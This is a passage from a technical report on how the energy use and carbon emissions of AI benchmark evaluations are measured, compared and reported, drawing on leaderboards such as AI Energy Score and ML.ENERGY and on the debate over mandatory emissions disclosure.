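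A model whose normal answers are verbose also causes more emissions outside evaluation, because users get the long answers too. For one story prompt, the official Qwen2-72B fine-tune wrote 1,444 characters and a community fine-tune called calme wrote 1,209, or 16% fewer. But one prompt can't explain a large gap in total emissions. Community models also aren't always concise. A community fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B wrote 5,821 characters for a blog post meant to be under 300 words.

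Short answers can also come from failure. The same Llama base model returned nothing for some IFEval questions. An empty answer takes almost no energy, so a model that fails this way looks efficient unless the reader also checks its score.

Test contamination would be harder to spot because it could also improve the score. If a fine-tune's training data included questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model might recall an answer in 100 tokens instead of working it out in 600. It would then appear both more accurate and more efficient. Hugging Face raises this possibility but doesn't test it. Someone could test it by giving the base model and the fine-tune new problems of similar difficulty and comparing the lengths of their answers. If the fine-tune's advantage shrinks on the new problems, contamination is a likely cause.

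All of these explanations involve the number of tokens, which the CO2 column doesn't show. The column also doesn't break emissions down by test, so a reader can't check whether the gap comes mostly from IFEval and MATH, the two tests that require written answers. The data support the claim that many community fine-tunes finished this set of tests sooner, but they don't establish that fine-tuning makes a model more efficient.

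### Evaluations on spare GPU time

Hugging Face ran the evaluations on GPUs in its cluster that were switched on but idle between jobs, so they would have drawn some power anyway. If an idle GPU draws 0.1 kW and an evaluation raises that to 0.4 kW, running the evaluation on eight GPUs adds 2.4 kW, or 0.65 kg of CO2 per hour, less than half of the leaderboard's 1.51 kg.

The column overstates what the leaderboard added to the cluster's emissions. The formula's estimate would be more accurate, though still too high, for someone who rented eight GPUs to repeat a test, because that person would be responsible for all of the power.

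Running evaluations in a cluster's spare time could also affect the ranking, because the cluster may pause a low-priority job when a more important one arrives. If the clock kept running during a pause, the formula would assume a draw of 5.6 kW while the model was idle. Hugging Face doesn't say whether this happened. It warns that its figures describe its own setup, not what a model emits in general. Since the formula uses maximum power, the figures are only a rough guide to emissions even on that setup.

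### Measuring models under controlled conditions

AI Energy Score and the ML.ENERGY Benchmark avoid many of these problems by measuring GPU energy directly. They differ mainly in how busy they keep the GPU.

Hugging Face launched the AI Energy Score ratings in February 2025 (*Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*, 2025). The project runs each model on 1,000 inputs per task on H100 GPUs, fixes the numerical precision for each task, and records the energy with CodeCarbon. It then awards one to five stars. Accuracy doesn't count towards the rating, so users have to check it separately.

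Comparing models by running time can understate the difference in their energy use. GritLM-7B took 3.8 times as long as all-MiniLM-L12 on the shortened English MTEB (3.11 hours against 0.81). On AI Energy Score's sentence-similarity task, GritLM-7B used about 26 times as much energy as bge-small-en-v1.5, a model about the size of all-MiniLM-L12 (5.03 Wh per 1,000 queries against 0.19).

The tasks differ, but a fixed amount of time in each MTEB run could account for the whole gap. If 43 minutes of each run went to work that doesn't depend on the model, such as preparing data and computing scores, the remaining times would be 2.39 and 0.09 hours, and their ratio would also be 26.

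The watt-hour figures are far more useful than the star ratings, which lose much of this detail. The project divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands. For sentence similarity, each band is about 1 Wh wide, so models that use 0.11 Wh and 0.97 Wh both get five stars.

Test dates also matter because software improvements can reduce a model's energy use. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter covered a year of such savings in a February 2026 issue. The project's guide omits software when it states that a model's energy figure stays consistent as long as the hardware, model and task don't change. AI Energy Score's table mixes tests from February and December 2025. It lists phi-4 at 28.74 Wh in February and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a fine-tune of the same size, at 18.42 Wh in December. The second model may have generated less text, or newer software may have run it more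 efficiently.

Chung and colleagues (2026) object mainly that AI Energy Score processes one input at a time, which leaves most of a large GPU idle even though the GPU still draws power. They found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

The ML.ENERGY Benchmark instead imitates a busy service. It sends many requests at once and measures energy only while the batch is full, which excludes the start and end of the run. It then calculates:

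energy per answer = (energy while busy ÷ tokens generated while busy) × average tokens per answer

Chung and colleagues report energy per answer rather than per token because some models write longer answers than others. In their 2025 tests, Mistral Large's answers were on average 36% longer than Mixtral 8×7B's.

Batch size can change which model uses less energy. Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini but can use less energy at larger batch sizes, because Mini needs three times as much memory to keep track of each conversation and so fewer conversations fit on the GPU at once. A benchmark that runs one question at a time would not show this advantage.

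The latest results came out in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the leaderboard, announced in The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026). They cover 46 models, seven tasks and 1,858 combinations of settings on H100 GPUs and the newer B200s. When Chung and colleagues required the same response speed from both GPUs, language models used less energy on the B200 in 63 of 72 comparisons. The B200's median saving was 35%, but its results ranged from 82% less energy than the H100 to 53% more.

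The ML.ENERGY figures are the better guide for choosing a model for a busy online service, while AI Energy Score is closer to the experience of one person sending one request at a time. Both projects compare GPU energy only. They can rank models fairly if the rest of the server increases each model's energy use by a similar proportion, but this assumption fails when the CPU does much of the work. In Chung and colleagues' tests of models that read video, the CPU couldn't prepare the input fast enough to keep the GPU busy.

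### One score for accuracy and emissions

An efficiency ranking means little if the more efficient model gives worse answers, so some researchers combine accuracy and emissions in one number. The simplest method divides the score by the emissions, but this rewards models that emit very little even if they score poorly. A model that scores 10 and emits 0.5 kg gets 20 points per kilogram, while one that scores 40 and emits 5 kg gets 8.

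In 2023, Moro, Ragazzi and Valgimigli, in *Carburacy*, proposed a measure that lets users choose how much weight to give each side:

Carburacy = e^(log_α R) ÷ (1 + β × C)

R is accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is emissions in kilograms of CO2. A higher α gives more credit for improving a low accuracy, and a higher β penalizes emissions more heavily. For running a finished model, Moro and colleagues count the emissions from a single input and set α to 10 and β to 100.

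Suppose model A has an accuracy of 0.40 and emits 1 g per input, while model B has an accuracy of 0.50 and emits 3 g. The winner depends on β and on the grid:

| Setting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| β = 100 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| β = 10 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| β = 100, on a grid five times cleaner | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Each model does the same work with the same energy in the last row as in the first, but the ranking changes because the electricity is cleaner. An error that multiplies both models' emissions by the same factor can also change the ranking, because the 1 in the formula prevents that factor from cancelling.

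Moro and colleagues say they chose the weights empirically and that others can tune them. When they trained models to summarise government reports, Carburacy peaked at around 100 training documents. Beyond that point, the gain in accuracy no longer justified the extra emissions with these weights, but the peak could come later with a lower β.

Publishing accuracy and energy separately avoids the problem of how to weight them. No weighting is needed if one model is better on both, and if each is better on one, readers can decide how much energy a gain in accuracy is worth to them.

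### Comparing one task with another

A task's total emissions depend heavily on how many texts it includes. If one MTEB task has 250,000 documents and another has 2,000, the first will usually emit more, even if the two kinds of work are equally demanding. Dividing emissions by the number of documents makes the comparison fairer, but a long document takes more computation than a short one. Dividing by tokens, with input and output tokens counted separately, makes it fairer still.

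AI Energy Score uses 1,000 inputs for every task, which removes the effect of dataset size but not of text length. Its classification texts contain 156,925 tokens in total, and its question-answering texts contain 10,904. Yet t5-small used 2.22 Wh on classification and 20.64 Wh on question answering, over nine times as much. The much larger t5-11b used 27.79 and 178.13 Wh, a ratio of 6.4. Question answering used more energy with both models, but how much more depended on the model.

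Output length is often the biggest factor. Chung and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B on conversation with its reasoning mode off and on graduate-level science questions with it on. They used the same GPU for both:

| | Conversation | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch tested | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

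The science answers were 11 times as long as the other task's, and each token took about twice as much energy, so each answer took 23 times as much energy. Long answers fill the GPU's memory, so fewer fit in a batch. Even with the batch size fixed at 128, a token in the science answers took 1.5 times as much energy. This is strong evidence that the science task uses more energy than the other for this model, because little else changed and the measurements explain the difference.

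AI Energy Score added a reasoning task in December 2025, which Luccioni and Gamazaychikov, in *AI Energy Score v2*, introduced. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning models used 30 times as much electricity on average as models without reasoning or with it switched off. The leaderboard's figures for five small models show much larger increases:

| Model | Text generation, Wh per 1,000 queries | Reasoning, Wh per 1,000 queries | Ratio |
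|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.83 | 547 | 46 |
| gemma-3-4b-pt | 34.39 | 11,811 | 343 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B-Instruct | 4.20 | 1,479 | 352 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.42 | 9,462 | 514 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.35 | 12,791 | 697 |

Reasoning can't explain all of the increase, because energy use also rose 343-fold for gemma-3-4b-pt, a base model with no reasoning mode. It may have kept generating text until it reached a length limit, as base models did on IFEval. Token counts would show whether that happened.

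Comparing tasks across studies is even harder. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and found that figures for a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of about 100. They differ mainly because studies count different equipment and define an answer differently. Bahi adjusted the estimates to include the whole server and the building's overhead, multiplying GPU-only figures by 1.72.

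After the adjustment, a short chat answer takes 0.34 Wh (range 0.16 to 0.99) and a reasoning answer takes 4.7 Wh (range 1.1 to 34). The central values differ by a factor of 14, but given the ranges, the factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to about 210. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study, so the ten aren't independent. Bahi's data support only the claim that a reasoning answer usually takes more energy, while Chung and colleagues' controlled test can support an estimate of how much more.

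### How MTEB shortened its English benchmark

Benchmark developers can reduce emissions by testing models on less data. Enevoldsen and colleagues cut the English MTEB to 2% of its documents, or 6% of its characters, in two stages.

Enevoldsen and colleagues first made each task smaller. In a retrieval task, a model must encode a whole collection of documents before searching it for those that answer a query. They used three existing search systems to rank the documents, kept the top 250 for each query, and limited each dataset to 1,000 queries. This reduced the largest collections from over 5 million documents to at most 250,000. For clustering, they encoded a 4% sample once and drew ten overlapping test sets from it, which made those tasks 16 times faster on average.

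Then they removed whole tasks. They used linear regression to predict each task's scores from the scores on the other tasks, and dropped the most predictable task. They repeated this until the correlation between predicted and real scores was below 0.9 for even the most predictable remaining task, but kept some predictable tasks to avoid losing a whole category. They also excluded MS MARCO and Natural Questions because developers often train on them. The benchmark went from 56 tasks to 41.

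To check the result, they compared how the old and new versions rank the same models, using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relationship. With d as the number of places each model moves and n as the number of models, and no ties:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation with the original was 0.97 after the first stage and 0.90 for the final version. If the comparison covered the 12 models in the paper's main results, a correlation of 0.90 means that the squared differences in rank added up to about 28. If every model had moved just one place, the total would be 12 and the correlation 0.96, so at least one model must have moved two or more places.

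Some of the change in ranking may be an improvement. Three small English models, including all-MiniLM-L12, did worse on the new version, and Enevoldsen and colleagues think this is because the models were trained on the two excluded datasets. Their scores on the old benchmark may therefore have been too high. A correlation with the old ranking doesn't show whether models moved because an unfair advantage was removed or because useful information was lost.

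Another limitation of the smaller document collections is that they contain the documents that three particular search systems ranked highly. If a future model prefers irrelevant documents that none of those systems would have chosen, most of those documents will be missing from the test, and the model's score will be too high. Enevoldsen and colleagues found no change in ranking among the models they tried, but very different models could still be affected.

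Cutting the benchmark further would be riskier. *Causal2Vec* (2025), a paper on turning language models into embedding models, reports that preliminary tests on only a few MTEB datasets could be significantly biased and miss the trends of the full benchmark. It uses 30 datasets from all the categories instead.

### Two days on an A100 and three hours on an H100

Dividing the old benchmark's "up to two days" on an A100 by GritLM-7B's 3.11 hours on an H100 gives a factor of 15, but this reflects both a smaller benchmark and a faster GPU. "Up to two days" is also a maximum for an unnamed group of models, while 3.11 hours is the time for one model.

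The old figure may also be wrong. *LLM2Vec* (2024), one of the two sources that Enevoldsen and colleagues cite for it, gives about 44 hours for a model that, like GritLM-7B, is based on Mistral-7B. But that run used eight A100s, so it took about 352 GPU-hours. The calculation below assumes 400 W for an A100 and 700 W for an H100.

| Starting point for the old version | Reduction in GPU-hours | Reduction in energy |
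|---|---|---|
| 48 hours on one A100 | 15 times | 9 times |
| 44 hours on eight A100s | 113 times | 65 times |

The new benchmark almost certainly produces lower emissions than the old one, because encoding 6% as many characters takes far less computation. The size of the reduction is uncertain by a factor of about seven.

The run time of the new version also varies. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026), a study of instructions for embedding models, reports 8 hours per model for the same shortened benchmark on one GPU, using clusters with AMD MI250x and NVIDIA GH200 GPUs. The 3.11-hour run used the same number of documents, so the extra time must come from the models, the hardware or the settings.

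Running both versions once with GritLM-7B on the same H100, with the same software and batch size, would settle the question. CodeCarbon's errors would largely cancel if the GPU did a similar share of the work in both runs. The result would still only show the saving per evaluation. If a benchmark that needs less compute leads people to test 15 times as many models, a 15-fold saving per evaluation leaves total emissions unchanged.

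### From evaluation to everyday use

For a company choosing a model, evaluation emissions may not predict the model's emissions in a product, even if they are measured perfectly, because the product uses the model differently than the benchmark does.

*Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study published by Microsoft, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models in efficient, large-scale services. It finds that well-known estimates and measurements made under other conditions are 4 to 20 times too high. A ranking of models would still hold if every figure were too high by the same factor, but it could reverse if the factors differed. For example, if model A's evaluation figure of 1 Wh were 4 times too high and model B's figure of 4 Wh were 20 times too high, A would take 0.25 Wh in use and B would take 0.20 Wh.

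Numerical precision gives a measured example of such a reversal. FP8 stores numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which should save energy. Chung and colleagues compared the two formats at different batch sizes:

| Batch size | FP8 used less energy in | Median change with FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 comparisons | +30% |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

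An evaluator who used small batches would advise against FP8, but a busy service that followed this advice would usually use more electricity. The number of GPUs can also make a comparison misleading. The 120-billion-parameter model GPT OSS could process at most 64 requests at once on one H100 but 2,048 on two, and its lowest energy use was 68% lower on two.

Models also do different work in deployment than in a benchmark. In MTEB's retrieval tasks, most of the energy goes to encoding documents. A search engine encodes each document once but encodes a new query for every search, so short queries may account for most of its energy use. A chatbot's users may ask for much longer answers than a multiple-choice test requires.

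Large differences between models are more likely than small ones to remain when settings such as batch size change. According to Michigan Engineering (2026), the energy needs of open models vary by a factor of 300 on some tasks. Batch size changes energy per token by a factor of three to five, so it is unlikely to eliminate a difference that large, but it could easily eliminate a 20% difference.

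da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, apply this kind of reasoning to the whole world. They looked for smaller models that score nearly as well as the best ones on public leaderboards, including MTEB and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They estimate that switching to those models would have cut AI's energy use by 27.8% in 2025, or 31.9 TWh.

One comparison of text generation models measured 8,035 J for an 8-billion-parameter model and 35,529 J for a 73-billion-parameter model. Both score 0.6 after rounding. The smaller model could run four times on every request and still use less energy, so the case for choosing it doesn't depend on a precise estimate.

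The worldwide figure is much weaker because it depends on treating models with similar benchmark scores as interchangeable for users, and on estimating each model's use from downloads and website visits. A model can match another's average score and still fail at the task a company needs. The energy ratio could also change on busy servers. A company can check both by running the two models on a sample of its own requests, at its usual batch size, and recording the energy used per acceptable answer.

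## Whether AI research should report its emissions

Few AI researchers publish their models' energy use, and without that figure a company can't weigh energy use against a model's score. Supporters of mandatory reporting claim that measurement leads to better choices, that disclosure changes what a field values, and that nobody can work out AI's total emissions without it. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

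### Choices that depend on measurement

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) wanted researchers to see resource use that papers usually left out. A single training run of their own language-analysis system took 120 GPU-hours and about $5 of electricity, but developing the system took 4,789 training jobs over 172 days, or about 2,000 times as many GPU-hours. They asked researchers to report training time and how sensitive a model is to its settings, so that anyone adapting the model could weigh its accuracy against the computation needed to retrain it.

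Some evidence suggests that people act on such figures. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) found in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that emissions could differ by a factor of 5 to 10 between data centres run by the same company in the same country. After reading drafts of the paper, some of their colleagues at Google moved the training of a large language model to a cleaner site.

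*On the Carbon Footprint of Economic Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Alonso-Robisco, Esparcia and Jareño, 2026) used CodeCarbon to test which prompts lead an AI assistant to write code that emits less. The assistant wrote code that sorts research papers by topic, which was then run on a fixed cloud machine. Adding general "green" language to the prompt had no reliable effect on emissions. Prompts that limited the work or gave explicit decision rules cut emissions substantially and produced equivalent topics. Without measurements, a researcher could easily have settled for the green language. The experiment didn't count the energy used by the AI assistant, so the overall saving is unknown.

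McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, propose a rule for choosing a model. A researcher runs a small pilot, finds the most accurate model, and accepts any other model whose accuracy A is close enough:

A(best) − A ≤ √(Δ(best)² + Δ²)

Here Δ is the uncertainty in each model's accuracy. The researcher then uses the accepted model with the lowest energy use or emissions. If the best model scores 80 ± 2 and a smaller one scores 78 ± 2, the gap is 2 and the limit is 2.8, so the smaller model qualifies.

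However, the rule is easier to satisfy when the pilot tests are less precise. If both uncertainties were ± 5, the limit would rise to 7.1 and a model that scored 73 would qualify. A researcher who uses the rule should first decide how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable, then test enough examples to detect it.

### Disclosure and what a field values

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, argued that researchers neglect efficiency because the field rewards accuracy. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers at each conference mainly aimed for better accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues wanted efficiency to become a standard criterion too, and asked authors to publish a "price tag" for developing, training and running a model. They described the cost of a result with a simple relationship:

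cost of a result ∝ cost of one example × number of examples × number of experiments

The 80 answers per question in *Don't Pass@k* multiplied its cost in the same way.

Others suggested ways to reward disclosure. Henderson and colleagues built an energy leaderboard for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed green badges at conferences and reporting requirements for submissions. Patterson and colleagues hoped researchers would start competing on emissions as well as accuracy.

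*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. No developer published energy or emissions figures before 2019. The share of models with such figures peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell sharply as companies released more commercial models and revealed less about them. By early 2025, the developers of most new notable models didn't publish enough information for outsiders even to estimate these figures.

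This record suggests that voluntary disclosure doesn't easily become a norm when companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. It doesn't show what a requirement would do. McGinness and colleagues propose requiring disclosure in conference papers and compare this to keeping a food diary, which can improve people's diets. They don't test whether researchers would respond the same way.

### Estimating totals from partial records

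*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates the emissions from training 5,227 models, each downloaded more than 5,000 times from Hugging Face. Where a developer had published too little information, the paper fills the gaps using the model's size, typical hardware and the developer's likely location. The estimated total is 60,000 tonnes of CO2e, plus or minus 24,000 tonnes.

They also compared their method with published figures for 292 models, leaving out unreliable disclosures and extreme errors. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figures. Rough totals are therefore possible without full disclosure. However, some developers still need to disclose, because the method uses their data to help fill the gaps for the others.

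Estimates for a single model can be much less accurate. For BLOOM, a language model trained in France, Wang and colleagues estimated emissions of 25 tonnes, almost exactly the published figure for the electricity used in training. But Morand and colleagues, who also count hardware manufacture, estimated 220 tonnes against a published range of 50 to 80. They attribute the gap to their assumptions about where the training took place and which electricity it used. Information from the developer about the training location would have prevented most of the error.

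The claim that total emissions can't be known without disclosure is stronger for evaluation than for training, because evaluation leaves less evidence. An evaluation run may leave only a score, and a failed run may leave no record at all, while a released model at least provides evidence of its size and developer.

### The "five cars" estimate

The best-known figure in this debate is an outside estimate that was wrong. Strubell and colleagues wanted to include the emissions from neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of model designs to find a good one. They used the example of Google's search for the Evolved Transformer, a more efficient version of the design behind most language models.

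The search paper reported 979 million training steps. A large Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs, so Strubell and colleagues calculated that the search would take 274,120 hours on the same hardware. They multiplied this time by the measured power, a PUE of 1.58 and the US average carbon intensity. The result was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including fuel.

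Patterson's group, which included everyone who wrote the search paper, published a correction in 2021. The search had used a smaller model and an eighth of the batch size to save time and money. Each step therefore needed one GPU instead of eight and took less than half the time.

| Calculation | Chip-hours | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Large model on P100s, average US data centre | 2,192,960 | 284 t |
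| Small model on P100s, average US data centre | 117,480 | 15.2 t |
| Small model on Google's TPU v2 chips in Georgia | 32,633 | 3.2 t |

The final figure is 88 times lower than the first. Correcting the misunderstanding about the model and batch size lowered it by a factor of 18.7, and replacing a hypothetical average data centre with the one Google used lowered it by a further factor of 4.7. Only the factor of 18.7 reflects an error, because Strubell and colleagues had stated their assumptions about the data centre.

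The table in "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" contained most of the data needed to avoid overestimating the search's emissions. One row listed the search as taking 32,623 hours on a TPU v2, almost exactly the number Patterson's group later used. Its emissions cell was blank because Google hadn't published the chip's power use. Using the 208 W that Google later disclosed and keeping the other assumptions the same, the estimate would have been about 4.6 tonnes.

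The press then made the figure more misleading by treating it as the emissions from training a typical AI model. Patterson and his co-authors compare architecture search to designing an efficient light bulb on a supercomputer, which is done once, so its emissions shouldn't be counted again for every bulb. They calculate that using the Evolved Transformer for one later chatbot, Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

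Luccioni, Strubell and colleagues agree that the press misused the number, and point out that the 2019 paper also listed a training run that emitted only 26 pounds. But they add that newer language models often exceed the "five cars" estimate. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, 40 times as much. That comparison uses the original 284 tonnes and doesn't mention the correction, which would make the ratio even larger.

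Both groups concluded that developers should publish their own figures. Patterson's group had an interest in showing that Google's emissions were low, but it supported the correction with measurements and a detailed calculation. The group also thanked Strubell for her suggestions on the 2021 paper.

### Is evaluation too small to matter?

The public evaluations described in this report use very little of the world's electricity. Wang and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection that data centres' share of world electricity demand will rise from about 1.3% in 2024 to 2.8% in 2030. The IEA's figures cover data centres of every kind, although Wang and colleagues refer to these as AI data centres. The worldwide estimate by da Silva Barros and colleagues implies electricity use of about 115 TWh for AI alone in 2025.

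An Open LLM Leaderboard entry of 5 kg of CO₂ corresponds to 18.5 kWh. If all 2,742 models had used that much, the total would be 51 MWh, or about one part in two million of AI's electricity use. Even a million runs like GritLM-7B's, at 4.64 kWh each with the wider boundary, would account for 0.004% of that use.

Long agent evaluations use more energy because an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task and reprocess its earlier work at each step. A hypothetical evaluation with 500 tasks and 2 million tokens per task would use a billion tokens. At ProMoral-Bench's assumed 2.5 J per token, that is about 694 kWh, or 150 GritLM runs. Using 0.5 to 6.3 J per token gives a range of 139 to 1,750 kWh. The lower end is more likely if the provider stores and reuses the processed text.

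Other uses of AI can consume far more energy than even the hypothetical agent evaluation. McGinness and colleagues cite a headline about an OpenAI engineer who processed 210 billion tokens in a week. At the same 2.5 J per token, that would take 146 MWh, as much as 210 such evaluations.

Private evaluation is harder to judge because the leading laboratories, which test models throughout development, don't publish how much of their computing goes to evaluation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that disclose none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes far more, but its 82% share for the development of Olmo 3 doesn't separate evaluation from other experiments.

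On present evidence, cutting emissions from public benchmarks would do almost nothing for the climate. The better reason to record energy during an evaluation is that the result can influence which model people use afterwards, and a company might run the chosen model billions of times. The measurement can only guide that choice well if the test resembles actual use, so benchmarks meant to guide users should measure energy at realistic batch sizes and answer lengths.

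### Rough figures and false precision

A bad number can be worse than none if people repeat it without its assumptions. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection to OpenAI. He said an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search, and someone then multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten. Of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with search, and only five explicitly called for transparency or caution.

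Software can print emissions figures with more decimals than the data support. The example entry in Hugging Face's *Displaying carbon emissions for your model* is 1.2345 grams, although the page warns that the result isn't exact. McGinness and colleagues state on their first page that their study emitted 2.49 kg. But the study used commercial models whose size is secret, and they describe their method for such models as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

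*Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (Hershcovich et al., 2022) warns against trusting automated tools blindly. That justifies rounding results and publishing ranges, but not withholding estimates. The 3 Wh figure spread because OpenAI hadn't published a better one. The "five cars" error arose because Google's architecture search paper scattered the details needed for an accurate estimate across several subsections. When researchers publish the hardware, running time and energy behind an estimate, others can correct it.

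### Carbon, energy, hours or operations

Some supporters of reporting would leave out carbon. Schwartz and colleagues argue that emissions depend so much on local electricity that researchers in different places can't compare them. A laboratory in West Virginia would report far higher emissions than one in Vermont for identical work. They also reject electricity use and running time for comparing models, because both depend on the hardware. They prefer the number of arithmetic operations, which is the same on any chip.

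Operation counts have the opposite problem, because they leave out much of what determines energy use, as Henderson and colleagues found with image classifiers. Adding the hardware's rated performance doesn't fix this. NVIDIA's V100 is rated at 1.5 times as much computation per watt as Google's TPU v3, but when Patterson and colleagues measured both on large language models, the TPU did twice as much per watt as the V100.

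The error can be large for language models that generate text. McGinness and colleagues use a standard approximation:

operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

They suggest assuming 50 billion active parameters for a leading commercial model, which gives 100 billion operations per token. An H100 is specified to perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 700 W, so one token would take 0.07 J. The timings in *Don't Pass@k* suggest 3.2 to 6.3 J per token, at least 45 times as much. The paper's models may be larger or smaller than 50 billion parameters, but much of the gap probably exists because a GPU generating text spends most of its time moving data instead of calculating.

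Each quantity suits a different purpose:

| Quantity | Useful for | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Comparing the amount of computation in two designs | How the programmer implemented the model |
| GPU-hours | Planning a budget or repeating a run | Chip, software and other jobs |
| Energy | Comparing models on the same equipment | Chip, software and batch size |
| CO2e | Adding up climate impact | All of the above, plus the grid and accounting method |

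For benchmarks, the objection to reporting carbon is largely right. Energy and GPU-hours should come first, because readers can convert energy into emissions using any carbon intensity but can't recover the energy from emissions alone. Still, leaving carbon out altogether would hide one of the easiest ways to reduce emissions, which is to run the same work on a cleaner grid.

### Rebound effects

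Even if reporting makes models more efficient, total energy use may rise. A direct rebound effect occurs when people use a system more because it has become more efficient. In an indirect one, they spend the time or money they save on something else that uses resources, as *Expert Assessment* (2025) explains. Economists call such a rise in total use Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

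*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency improves, and demand is elastic, meaning that people buy much more when the price falls. How elastic demand is decides whether the total falls or rises. Suppose the energy and cost of an evaluation both fall to a tenth, and the number of runs grows by a factor of 10^ε, where ε is the elasticity:

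| Elasticity (ε) | Number of runs | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 10% of before |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | 100% |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | 158% |

Electricity is only part of the cost of computing, so a tenfold cut in energy use lowers that cost by less than a factor of ten unless computing time also falls.

AI has become more efficient, but its energy use has still risen. Google cut the energy for a median Gemini prompt by a factor of 33 in a year, but *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the company expects growing energy demand to make its emissions harder to reduce. Morand and colleagues found that the energy used to train notable models grew exponentially from 2013 to 2025, even as chips became much more efficient. In their simulation, emissions from training new models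 still rose when electricity became 25% cleaner every year from 2019, an 82% cut in carbon intensity by 2025.

This pattern is consistent with a rebound, as Morand and colleagues say, but it doesn't prove one. Companies might have trained larger models anyway, using even more energy on less efficient chips. To show a rebound, researchers would need to estimate how much computing people would have done without the efficiency gains.

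Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. They reported that machine learning had stayed below 15% of Google's energy use for three years, and argued that training emissions would fall if the whole field adopted the best practices. But Morand and colleagues point out that Google's total energy use was growing, so machine learning used more energy even though its share was steady.

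The Green AI proposal also has two aims that can conflict. Schwartz and colleagues want research to use less computing per result and to be cheap enough for a student with a laptop. If the proposal succeeds, more people will run experiments. Patterson's group acknowledged in 2021 that cheaper training could increase energy use, but preferred that risk to continuing with inefficient models.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, criticise the debate's focus on AI's direct impacts. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* uses their work to argue that voluntary commitments won't be enough. Rebound is a serious objection to the idea that reporting alone will reduce emissions. It is also a reason to report more, because energy per task can fall while total energy use rises. Publishing both a benchmark's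 energy per run and its number of runs would show whether this was happening.

### Whether the research is worth its emissions

Useful research can justify its emissions, and a large carbon figure may unfairly discourage it. Training Google's translation model GShard-600B used 24 MWh of electricity and produced 4.3 tonnes of emissions. Patterson and his co-authors estimated in 2021 that the model could serve 2 billion people. For that many users, training emitted about 0.002 g per person, less than the 0.014 g they give for a text message. The per-person figure doesn't include the electricity used to translate.

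Spending more energy on research can also save energy later. In one example, training takes 10% of a model's energy and use takes 90%. Doubling the training energy to find a design that needs 20% less energy in use lowers the total to 92% of the original (20% for training and 72% for use). An evaluation that identifies the more efficient model can likewise save more energy than it uses.

Weighing benefits against costs requires knowing the costs, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* argues. Claims about benefits need checking too. Luccioni and colleagues traced the popular claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group. The report didn't include the calculation, and the estimate appears to extrapolate from the firm's experience with individual clients to the whole planet.

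A requirement to report emissions doesn't forbid experiments that produce high emissions. McGinness and colleagues compare it to medical research, where scientists calculate how many patients they need before starting a trial. An evaluator can likewise calculate how many test questions and repeated answers to use. The smallest evaluation isn't always the best, because testing too few wastes the whole run if the result is inconclusive.

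### What conferences, platforms and laws ask for

As of late 2026, most reporting rules cover computing resources or energy, and few cover emissions. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper gives the hardware type, memory and running time needed to repeat each experiment, and they may answer no if they explain why. The checklist for the main language processing conferences covers the number of parameters, the total computing budget and the hardware. In *Counting Carbon*, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) welcomed such checklists but found that carbon reporting still varied widely.

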